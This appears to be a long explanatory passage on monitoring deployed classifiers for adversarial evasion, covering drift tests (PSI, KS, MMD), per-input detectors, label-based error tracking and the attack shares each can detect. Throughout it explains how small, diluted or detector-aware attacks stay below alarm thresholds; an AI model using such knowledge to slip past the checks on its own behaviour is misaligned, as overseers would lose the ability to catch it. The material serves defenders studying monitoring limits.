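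A threshold that suits a large window can cause frequent false alarms with a small one. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated a month of daily checks on census data with a PSI threshold of 0.2. With 50 inputs a day, the check raised an alarm every day although nothing had changed.

Classifier checks can have the same problem. Singh's check raised an alarm when the classifier's AUC (area under the curve) reached 0.6. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen current input a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen reference input, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Even a perfect classifier can pick out only the attacker's inputs and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC therefore can't exceed 0.5 + e/2 except by chance, where e is the attacker's share of current inputs. An attacker with less than 20% of the traffic would stay below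 a threshold of 0.6 no matter how many inputs the organisation collected.

However, fixed thresholds are popular because significance tests on large samples can flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and 50.5% men later, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is highly significant, although hardly anyone at the bank would care about the change. The PSI is only about 0.0001. A bank that switched from PSI to significance tests would detect smaller attacks, but it would also have to investigate many changes like this one.

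### A benchmark from 2018

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They trained an image classifier, altered some of the test images, and checked whether each method could tell the altered set from unaltered images at a 5% significance level.

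The alterations included random noise, rotations and other transformations, the removal of images of one class, and adversarial examples. The adversarial examples were made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. Either 10%, 50% or 100% of the images were altered, and each experiment was repeated on five random splits of the data. The methods were given between 10 and 10,000 images, except for MMD, which was limited to 1,000 because it was too slow.

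The best method ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output scores, one per class, with a Bonferroni correction. Across all the alterations, it detected 70% of the changes with 1,000 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 51% and 67%, respectively. The table shows some of the best method's detection rates.

| Images tested | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
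|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, average over the three shares | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| All alterations, 10% of images altered | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| All alterations, 100% of images altered | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The rate of 0.83 for adversarial examples is an average that includes experiments in which half or all of the images were adversarial. Few attackers supply half of a model's inputs. When 10% of the images were altered, the method detected about half of all changes using 1,000 images and two-thirds using 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that, at this share, it may be better to look for unusual individual inputs than to compare whole sets. They did not test smaller shares.

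The results for adversarial examples also depend on testing the classifier's outputs. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran part of the benchmark with tests on the images themselves. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, two versions of the KS test never detected the adversarial examples, and MMD detected them in 7% of runs. The attack hardly changes the pixels but is meant to change the classifier's answer, so testing the outputs is more promising.

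Rabanser and colleagues wrote that their method was "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". The test compares a few numbers computed from each image, and many different images produce the same numbers, so the inputs can change without affecting the test. The researchers thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident. The adversarial examples in their benchmark came from an attack designed to fool the classifier but not the drift test.

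These tests can be very sensitive to harmless differences. MNIST comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random, but the tests detected a significant difference between the two sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

### Measurements on real records

More recent studies have tested drift checks on records from real organisations. None of the studies involved an attack on the model, but they show how large a change has to be before a check detects it.

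In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They applied MMD to the outputs of their model, which predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The check detected differences between age groups, between patients admitted from nursing homes and other patients, and between some kinds of hospital. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It did not detect a difference between men and women, or the switch to a more sensitive version of another blood test.

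The check also found no overall change between the COVID-19 pandemic period and earlier years. But when it was applied to the same records using a moving 14-day window, it detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave. A check over a long window could similarly miss a short attack, because weeks without an attack reduce the attack's share of the data.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detection on X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared. In its experiments, successful detection depended heavily on the number of images, and a model's performance did not reliably indicate whether its inputs had drifted.

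The largest of these studies is also the closest to the question of attack share. Pullu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the company's recommendation system. They gave each row an artificial yes-or-no label, split the table into 50 consecutive batches, and changed some of the labels in the later batches but left the other columns unchanged. They then compared each batch of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows.

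The strong version of the experiment changed up to about 26% of the labels in an affected batch. A faster, approximate form of MMD raised an alarm for 80.4% of the affected batches and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. The weak version changed at most about 1.4% of the labels in a batch, or between 0.29% and 0.57% across the whole table. The same check detected none of these affected batches, and another method that could handle full batches did little better.

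Too few rows probably did not cause this failure. In the weak version, the proportion of "yes" labels should have risen from about 22% by roughly 0.6 percentage points, more than four times the sampling error for windows of this size. A test of that column alone might have detected the change if batches normally differed only by chance. But the check combined 11 columns, and its threshold depended on how much the unchanged batches varied. Daily traffic patterns made one of those batches unusual, and that batch raised the threshold but still set off a false alarm. The paper describes the result as the failure point of this set-up, not a fundamental limit.

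The choice of columns can also ruin a check. Pullu and colleagues found that a column-by-column KS test raised an alarm for every batch, changed or not. Two columns contained identification numbers, which always differed between the reference rows and the current batch because of how the researchers had sampled the data. Singh's simulation gave nearly the opposite ranking. When Singh gradually shifted one column, people's ages, by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. A column-by-column test suits a change in one column, provided the other columns are stable. An organisation therefore can't pick the best test from published rankings alone. It would do better to insert artificial changes into its own data and see which ones its check detects.

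### Changes that more data will not reveal

Testing each column separately misses any change that affects only the relationship between columns, however many inputs an organisation collects. Suppose half of a bank's payments are large and half are small, half take place by day and half by night, and most large payments take place by day. If the large payments move to the night and the small ones to the day, neither column's distribution changes, so a KS test on each will find nothing. MMD on both columns together could detect the change.

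Concept drift is even harder to detect, since the inputs may not change. Pullu and colleagues also tested artificial data in which only the relation between inputs and labels changed. Single-column comparisons of the inputs missed the change in four of the five kinds of data, and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the software generated that data. MMD detected the change in all five when they included the labels with the inputs, though this may partly reflect a change in how common each label was. The imaginary bank could run the same test, but only after waiting about a month for most of its labels.

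Most drift detectors compare two windows of data. Hinder and colleagues proved more generally that, for several common ways of choosing these windows, some changes over time will never trigger an alarm, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of distance. The choice of windows, not the distance measure, determines which changes go undetected, so replacing a KS test with MMD does not solve the problem. Simulations with MMD agreed with the theory in almost every case.

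The proof shows that such changes exist but does not show that attackers have exploited them. To exploit one, an attacker would need to know or guess how the organisation chooses its windows, and to control when the change happens. Running several detectors with different windows makes this harder, because the change then has to escape all of them.

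## Why subtle evasion is hard to see, and when it becomes visible

Comparing batches of inputs can reveal evasion only if adversarial examples differ statistically from normal inputs and the monitor receives enough of them for the difference to be measurable. Researchers have argued about this difference since 2017, mostly using images, and recent tests usually find it when every image in a batch is adversarial. Real traffic seldom contains such batches. An attacker may need only one altered input, and one input among a million barely changes any statistic.

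### Fifty adversarial examples

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tried the MMD test on three datasets: MNIST's handwritten digits, Android apps (some of them malware), and blood samples from people with and without breast cancer. They compared sets of adversarial examples with sets of normal inputs at a 5% significance level, and counted an attack as detected only if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. The table shows how many adversarial examples were needed for detection.

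| Attack | What it changes | Digits | Android apps | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Every value, slightly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency-map attack | A few values, chosen one at a time | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | Many values | 10 | 10 | No result |
| Attack on a decision tree | One or two values | Not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

Fifty examples were usually enough for the test to detect an attack. The clearest exception was the decision-tree attack on digits. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple conditions, so an attacker can often change the answer by altering a single pixel. The altered digits were no further from the training images (an MMD of 0.100) than ordinary test images were (0.105). The saliency-map attack changed about 20 pixels per digit, which raised the MMD only to 0.14, and the test needed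 100 examples to detect it.

The results for Android apps are less realistic. Each feature of an app is either 0 or 1, but two of the attacks produced values in between, which Grosse and colleagues admitted are easy to spot without a statistical test. Grosse and colleagues also let the attacks change any feature without checking whether the malware would still work.

Testing each class of input separately, a form of slicing, made the test more sensitive. For apps altered with the fast gradient sign method, the number needed for detection fell from 50 to 10.

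### A stronger attack

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term is the size of the change. The second, ℓ(x′), falls as the classifier's output gets closer to the answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average change had a length of 0.169. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length would alter each colour value by less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

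The MMD test found no significant difference with 100 of these images. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with 10,000 images, the whole test set. The attack included no step to evade the MMD test, so the test failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

Carlini and Wagner also showed why detectors can look better on MNIST than on other images. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly 0, whereas adversarial examples usually have small positive values there. An attacker could avoid leaving this clue by not changing those pixels, and the clue doesn't exist in CIFAR-10 images. One detector they studied scores how typical an image is, and on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

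### Three changes to the test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the earlier test fails on CIFAR-10, but they attributed the failure to how researchers had used it and made three changes.

The first was a new kernel. The earlier one scored the similarity of two images by comparing their pixels. Two ordinary photographs of cats differ far more in their pixels than a photograph and its adversarial version do, so the attack hardly affects the scores. Gao and colleagues instead compared the features that the classifier computes in its second-to-last layer, just before it chooses an answer. An adversarial example has to change these features to change the answer. Their kernel is

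k(x, y) = [(1 − a) × s(x, y) + a] × q(x, y)

where s is the similarity of the two images' features, q is the similarity of their pixels, and a is a number between 0 and 1. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) makes a similar point about malware: two-sample tests can give different results depending on how the samples are represented.

They also tuned the kernel to maximise the test's power. The earlier researchers had not optimised the kernel's settings, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance. Gao and colleagues' software adjusts these settings to make MMD²/σ as large as possible, where σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies by chance. It tunes on one part of the data and tests on the rest, because using the same images for both would exaggerate the difference. In the main experiments, tuning used 500 normal and 500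 suspect images, which a monitor would have to collect before testing.

The third change was a correction for dependent samples. The usual way to get a p-value, shuffling the two sets together, assumes that the images are independent. But an attacker may make several adversarial examples from one photograph, and shuffling then gives too many false alarms. Gao and colleagues replaced it with the *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the terms of the calculation by random weights, each partly dependent on the one before. This dependence was slight in practice, because their chosen setting gives neighbouring weights a correlation of only about 0.007.

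With 500 images per set, the new test detected all six attacks tried, including a version of Carlini and Wagner's, more often than the older tests did. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on photographs of house numbers and 4.9% on a larger image collection, close to the intended 5%. It took about 12.5 seconds to run, compared with 1.2 seconds for the old one.

### Newer tests, and why a difference must exist

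*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how the 2021 test performs with less data. Every image in each batch was adversarial, with each colour value changed by at most 4 of 255 levels. The test detected 29% of batches of 10 images and 83% of batches of 50.

Their own test, USAD, detected every batch of 10. It measures how widely the classifier's features are spread across a batch and how much an image's features change when the software adds a little random noise to it, both of which MMD largely ignores. Adversarial examples can be more or less scattered than normal images, and their features tend to be less stable because they often lie close to the boundary between two answers. When the attacker also tried to minimise USAD's statistic, the test still detected 82% of batches of 10 and all batches of 30.

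Attacks that make the smallest possible change remain difficult to detect. In a separate experiment with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the measure of spread alone detected 45% of batches of 50. When the attacker adapted that attack to USAD, the full test detected 44.8%.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *DDAD* that a classifier's error rate on adversarial inputs can exceed its error rate on normal inputs by no more than a measure of the distance between the two distributions. An attacker who makes adversarial inputs statistically closer to normal ones therefore lowers the maximum error rate those inputs can cause.

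Suppose a classifier gets 5% of normal images wrong and all of an attacker's images wrong. The error rates on the two distributions differ by 95 percentage points, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.95. However, a monitor can't measure these error rates until it has the true labels. The argument proves that the distributions differ, but not that a test of the images or their features will detect the difference.

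These results may not carry over to card fraud. Image attacks start with a normal image and push it slightly away from what the classifier expects, but a thief who replaces a €900 phone with three €300 gift cards starts with a suspicious payment and makes it more ordinary. Apart from being fraudulent, the resulting payments may differ little from honest ones.

### One hostile input in a large batch

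In most of these experiments, every image in the suspect batch was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner described the 2017 set-up as one where the defender knows that a set contains either only adversarial examples or only natural images. Few organisations receive traffic sorted this way.

Zhou and colleagues also tested mixed batches, using an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm. With no attack, the rate should be about 5%.

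| Attack share | 2021 test, 1,000 images | USAD, 100 images | USAD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

When adversarial examples made up 10% of a batch, the 2021 test did no better than chance, even with 100 of them in the batch. USAD did much better, but it too was close to chance at 1%. This is partly because each test compared the batch with only 100 normal images, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the noise from those 100. An organisation with years of past data could use a much larger reference window, but it might still need very large batches to detect small shares. USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 images at a 10% share. If the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the share, matching that rate would take about 5,000 images at 1% and 50 million at 0.01%.

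The extreme case is a single hostile input. Suppose a bank's software reads the amounts on photographed cheques, and a thief alters a few pixels so that the software reads €900 as €9,000. If the bank handles 100,000 cheques that day, the average amount rises by eight cents. If an antivirus company scans a million files and one of them is malware altered to look harmless, the share of files with any given property can change by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

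A single hostile input becomes harder to detect as the batch grows. In a batch of n inputs, its share is 1/n, while the noise in a proportion shrinks only as 1/√n. The noise is therefore on the order of ten times the signal in a batch of 100, and a thousand times in a batch of a million.

Common monitoring software makes subtle evasion harder to see because it tests requests in large batches, which dilute an attack. Seldon's *Deployment*, a guide to a library of monitoring tools, gives an example in which the drift detector collects 5,000 requests before testing them. Smaller batches dilute an attack less but require more tests, which produce more false alarms. A million requests make 20,000 batches of 50, and at a 5% significance level about 1,000 of them would set off an alarm even if there were no attack.

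Grouping requests by sender can produce the kind of batch these tests need. If one account submits 50 altered images in a row, they make up 0.005% of a million requests but 100% of that account's recent traffic. Grouping works against an attacker who reuses an account, for example to prepare the evasion by querying the model repeatedly, but not against one who sends a single image.

An alarm about a batch also doesn't identify which inputs are hostile. Rejecting the whole batch would reject honest customers' inputs too. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by passing flagged images through a network that removes noise and then classifying the cleaned versions. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributed to the alarm.

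### Detectors that judge each input separately

A detector that examines one input at a time doesn't depend on what share of the inputs are attacks. Grosse and colleagues proposed one in the same 2017 paper, because their batch test couldn't identify individual inputs. They retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it put more than 99% of fast-gradient examples and 84% of saliency-map examples into that class.

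Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, instead use two networks, the ordinary classifier and a near-copy retrained on compressed images. Image compression discards fine detail, including some of what an attacker adds. When they altered CIFAR-10 images with the fast gradient sign method, the ordinary network classified 62.7% correctly, and the near-copy, given compressed versions of the same images, classified 81.6% correctly.

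The detector exploits this disagreement in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the software records how each network's features normally vary within each class.
2. When a new image arrives, the software makes several copies with a little random noise and runs them through both networks.
3. For each network, it calculates how far the image is from every class.
4. It compares the two lists of distances and flags the image if they differ by more than a threshold.

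On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 97.8% to 100% of adversarial images, depending on which of seven attacks produced them. It flagged none of the 10,000 clean test images.

Despite that zero, the detector could still raise false alarms on new images, because the threshold was set so that none of those same 10,000 images would exceed it. If the threshold were exactly the highest score among them, a new clean image would have about one chance in 10,000 of exceeding it, or about 100 false alarms per million requests. With 95% confidence, the rate would be below 300 per million. The threshold also includes an added margin, so the true rate may be lower, provided that new images resemble the test images.

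Other detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. Seldon's guide describes one that reconstructs each input with a second network and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction. The guide sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, which means 50,000 false alarms per million normal inputs. The table compares several detectors, including some that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, on the assumption that 100 of every million requests are adversarial.

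| Detector | Images | Source of the rates | Attacks detected | False alarms per million | Proportion of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares a network with its compressed-image twin | CIFAR-10 | Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas | 97.8–100% | About 100 | About half |
| Switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes | MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 96% | Under 10,000 | About 1% or more |
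| Compares answers for the original and a reconstruction | CIFAR-10 | Seldon | Not stated | 50,000 | At most 0.2% |
| Reads the classifier's internal layers with a second network | CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 81% | 280,000 | 0.03% |
| Adds an "adversarial" class | CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 70% | 400,000 | 0.02% |

A company couldn't have staff check 50,000 alarms to find at most 100 attacks, but it could let software respond. In Seldon's example, the system answers a flagged request using the reconstructed input, so the only harm from a false alarm is a possible loss of accuracy on that request. According to the guide, this raises the classifier's accuracy on attacked images from almost 0% to well over 80%.

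Most of these detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten earlier detectors they examined, usually by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises. Against the detector with an extra class, their attack on MNIST succeeded every time and changed the image only about 10% more than it would have without the detector. Zhou and colleagues did the same to a more recent detector that judges single images, and it caught none of the adversarial examples. None of the seven attacks used to test the compressed-twin detector was designed to evade it, so its 97.8% result is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

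### When many attackers use the same trick

Attackers have reason to copy an evasion that works, and copying raises its share of the traffic. This matters most for spam, phishing (fake messages and websites that collect passwords) and malware, where hostile inputs can be a large part of the traffic.

Suppose a mail provider receives a million messages a day, of which 200,000 are phishing, and its filter blocks 95% of those. If a sender of 200 phishing messages finds a wording that always gets through, the filter's detection rate falls to about 94.9%, which nobody would notice. If the senders of half the phishing messages then copy the wording, the detection rate falls to 47.5%. The proportion of all mail that the filter blocks drops from about 19% to 9.5%, and an ordinary check on the model's outputs would show that within a day, before anyone had labelled a message. The change would be much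 smaller at the imaginary bank. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent and the classifier's detection rate also fell from 95% to 47.5%, the share of payments declined would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) gives a reason to expect attackers to converge on the same trick. It reports tests of four kinds of classifier on a public set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. All four separated phishing sites from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.979, but they were about equally open to evasion. The lowest-cost successful evasions had a median cost of 2, in the study's units for changes to a site's features, and over 80% of them relied on the same three features.

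If attackers choose the easiest evasion, those three features should shift together, but the study only calculated which evasions were easiest and did not observe which ones criminals chose. Suppose that 1% of the sites a classifier checks are phishing sites, and that 30% of those start altering the same feature. Its frequency changes by at most 0.3 percentage points across all sites, but by up to 30 points among phishing sites. By the 1/e² rule, a comparison limited to phishing sites would need roughly 10,000 times fewer sites to detect the change. However, the classifier has labelled the phishing sites that evade it as legitimate, so the comparison has to use sites that victims or other services have reported.

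Many criminals don't design their own evasion. They use phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found that the kits' evasion methods had not changed in any critical way over the years, and that 284 kits had none. That makes the sites easier to recognise, but it doesn't help a drift check much, because a trick that has been common for years is already in the reference window and doesn't register as drift.

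Phishing sites often block automated scanners so that a detector never sees the fake page. *PhishLumos* (2025) tested two detectors that look for copied logos and page layouts. On pages that the scanner couldn't open, their F1 scores were 0.023 and 0.000. The F1 score combines the proportion of phishing pages caught with the proportion of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

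Refusing scans hides the content of each page, but the same error from hundreds of pages is conspicuous. The PhishLumos system used the error message "403 Forbidden" in a detection rule, together with the server's address and a range of dates. Ordinary monitoring already counts software errors, so a security company could notice a sudden rise in refused scans without any special test for adversarial examples.

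Evasion doesn't always spread fast enough to cause a sudden drop in performance. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) describes phishing detectors slowly becoming obsolete as attackers change their methods. *PhishingHook* (2025) tested detectors for phishing contracts on Ethereum, which are blockchain programs that trick people into handing over money. It trained three detectors on contracts from October 2023 to January 2024 and tested them on each of the next nine months. Their performance declined only slightly. The area under the F1 curve for the whole period, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for the most stable detector and 0.79 for the least stable.

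A decline that slow would be hard to see by comparing one month with the last. Running the original model on newly labelled contracts every month, as the PhishingHook test did, would make it easier to see.

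## Tracking errors through later outcomes and customers' reports

A drift check doesn't show whether a model's answers are right. An organisation needs outcomes to judge that, such as disputed card payments or customer complaints. Mink and colleagues expected poisoning to show up in such data because it can change a model's accuracy a great deal. Evasion usually causes far fewer errors. A few extra errors are hard to notice among those the model already makes, when labels arrive late and cover only some of its answers.

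### Matching answers with outcomes

When the imaginary bank's classifier scores a payment, the bank's software stores the payment number, score, decision, time and model version. If the cardholder disputes the payment three weeks later, the software looks up the number and marks the decision as wrong. It should count the error on the day of the payment, not the day of the dispute. Disputes over one day's frauds arrive over several weeks, so counting them by arrival date would spread the errors from a one-day attack across a month.

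The bank then needs an average over recent cases. It can use a sliding window, such as the last 10,000 labelled payments, or a fading average, which gives older cases less and less weight:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × latest case

An exponentially weighted error rate counts each case as 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and multiplies the weight of earlier cases by α whenever a new one arrives. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the effective sample size of such an average as (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 1,999 cases when α = 0.999. If 5% of answers are normally wrong, an average of 1,999 cases has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, which would easily hide an attack that raised the error rate by 0.1 points.

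### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to classify sellers' listings as permitted or prohibited, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. The marketplace receives 100,000 listings a day, and staff check a random 1,000 of them. An attacker finds a way to disguise prohibited goods and posts 100 such listings a day, or 0.1% of the total, all of which the model accepts.

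Without the attack, the model would have been right about 95% of the same number of listings, so the error rate rises by 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095 percentage points, from 5% to 5.095%. The formula for drift checks also works here, with the error rate as the proportion p:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.00095² ≈ 413,000

The marketplace therefore needs about 413,000 labelled listings for an 80% chance of detecting the attack at a two-sided significance level of 5%. At 1,000 a day, that takes more than a year.

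| Attack share | Error rate during the attack | Labelled cases needed | Time at 1,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 41 | About an hour |
| 1% | 5.95% | 4,100 | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 5.095% | 413,000 | 413 days |
| 0.01% | 5.0095% | 41 million | 113 years |

As with drift checks, these figures assume that the marketplace knows its normal error rate exactly and that the rate doesn't vary for other reasons. They also assume that all of the attacker's listings succeed. If only half did, the marketplace would need about four times as many labels.

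Attacks are easier to detect when the model is more accurate, because fewer ordinary errors obscure the ones the attacker causes. If the normal error rate were 1%, detecting the 0.1% attack would take about 79,000 labelled cases.

### The Drift Detection Method

An organisation that watches an error rate continuously needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed for models that learn the correct answer after each prediction. After i labelled cases, the software calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation:

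s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It then applies two thresholds:

- a warning, when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- an alarm, when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

After an alarm, the software trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the alarm level, the software treats the warning as false.

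Suppose the marketplace has labelled 10,000 listings and found a 5% error rate. Then s_min is about 0.22 percentage points, and the alarm level is 5.65%. If an attack with a 1% share then begins, p climbs slowly because it still includes the 10,000 earlier listings. On average, the alarm comes after about 11,000 more labelled listings.

At a 0.1% share, the alarm on average never goes off. The attack raises p more slowly than s shrinks, so p + s keeps falling, and the software resets its standard of normal performance to each new low. To get an alarm, the marketplace would need about a million labelled listings from before the attack and 1.1 million more during it.

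Gama and colleagues tested DDM on much larger changes. In several of their eight artificial datasets, the change made every correct answer wrong. On one dataset, a neural network that used DDM finished with an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 35.1% without it. DDM also raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed. These results suggest that DDM would respond quickly to an attack that ruined a model, but they give little indication of whether it would detect one that added an error per thousand answers.

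Some later detectors have the opposite weakness because their threshold is fixed. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe a variant called EDDM, which measures how many cases pass between one error and the next. It tracks the average gap plus twice the standard deviation, and gives a warning when this total falls below 95% of its highest value so far and an alarm when it falls below 90%. At a 5% error rate, errors are 20 cases apart on average. An attack that makes up 0.1% of cases shortens the gap to 19.6 and leaves the total at about 98% of its former value, so it would not cause a genuine warning however much data was collected. Khan and Sadaoui also note that EDDM is prone to false alarms when data are noisy.

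### A test that allows continuous checking

Testing an error rate on fresh data every day at a 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Retesting all the data collected so far wastes less of it, but the chance of at least one false alarm still rises with every check.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how often the organisation looks. It works in three steps:

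1. Before deployment, the organisation measures the model's error rate on labelled data and calculates an upper bound, U, which the true rate probably doesn't exceed.
2. After deployment, as labels arrive, it calculates a lower bound, L, on the error rate since deployment.
3. It raises an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

The tolerance is the largest increase the organisation is willing to ignore. U has a small probability, say 2.5%, of being too low. L comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds with a small probability, say another 2.5%, that any of them is ever too high. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the model's whole life.

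In simulations, the researchers recomputed an ordinary lower bound with each new observation. The bound should have been wrong 10% of the time, but its error rate soon exceeded that, while the error rate of their own bound stayed within 10%. Correcting the ordinary bound for the number of checks made it so cautious that it would have missed more real changes.

The guarantee makes small attacks harder to detect. In most of their experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas ignored error-rate increases of up to 5 percentage points. With the marketplace's normal error rate of 5%, an attacker could force errors on up to 5.3% of listings indefinitely without exceeding that tolerance.

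A tolerance of zero wouldn't solve this, because the bounds themselves leave a margin. One simple way to calculate U is to use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/0.025)/2n) to the error rate measured on n cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To get it below the 0.095 points that a 0.1% attack adds, the marketplace would need about two million labelled listings from before deployment. Tighter bounds that make use of errors being rare reduce this to several hundred thousand.

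L also describes the average since deployment, which dilutes a late attack. If the marketplace has 100 quiet days and an attack then forces errors on 10% of listings for ten days, the average over all 110 days rises by less than 0.9 points. The organisation can avoid this by starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any test does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 days, so the organisation may want to set that chance much lower.

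Newer methods of this kind also take longer to detect a small attack. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is longer when the change raises the error rate by a smaller amount.

### Looking at one category, or one kind of error

The marketplace can detect the attack much sooner if it is concentrated in one category. Suppose all 100 of the attacker's listings are for watches, a category that receives 1,000 listings a day. The attack then makes up 10% of watch listings and raises their error rate from 5% to 14.5%. Detecting this rise takes about 41 labelled watch listings, or 58 after allowing for the greater noise during the attack. Staff already check about ten watch listings a day, so they would have enough after six days instead of 413.

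The marketplace doesn't know in advance which category to watch. If it has 100 categories and applies a Bonferroni correction, the number of labels needed rises from 58 to about 123, or 12 days' worth, which is still a large improvement. But if an attacker spreads listings evenly across the categories, they make up only 0.1% of each one, and checking by category doesn't make them easier to detect. Categories with few listings may also take months to supply enough labels.

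Organisations can also separate errors by kind. Suppose the mail filter in the earlier example, which blocks 95% of phishing messages, also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. If phishing makes up 20% of mail, the filter misclassifies about 1.8% of messages. If phishing rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 2.6%, which could trigger a false alarm even though the filter is no worse at recognising either kind of message. To avoid this, Prati and de Faria monitor the proportion of each class that the model classifies correctly. In their tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, their detector raised no extra false alarms when the mix of classes changed, unlike detectors that tracked the overall error rate.

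Separating errors by type also helps the bank, because missed frauds are a small share of the payments it handles. Suppose its classifier normally misses 300 frauds in a million payments, and a gang adds 200 more, raising the rate from 0.03% to 0.05%. If cardholders eventually dispute every missed fraud, the bank can detect the change from about 70,000 payments, which is less than two hours' traffic. Day-to-day variation in fraud would make the bank wait longer, but its main problem is getting the labels.

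A drawback of small slices is that some have no detection rate. If a shop has no confirmed frauds this week, the calculation divides zero by zero. Prati and de Faria point out that software often fills the gap with 0% or 100%, which causes a sudden jump on the monitoring screen. They recommend reporting no value.

### Labels that arrive late or never

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its true label the *blind period*. In regulated financial institutions, checks and approvals lengthen this period, so confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

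The order in which labels arrive can also make error rates misleading. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent transactions get their labels quickly, while most genuine ones get theirs only after a fixed period. A week after a given day's payments, the bank may have 100 disputes over payments it accepted and none confirmed as genuine, so its error rate among labelled accepted payments would be 100%.

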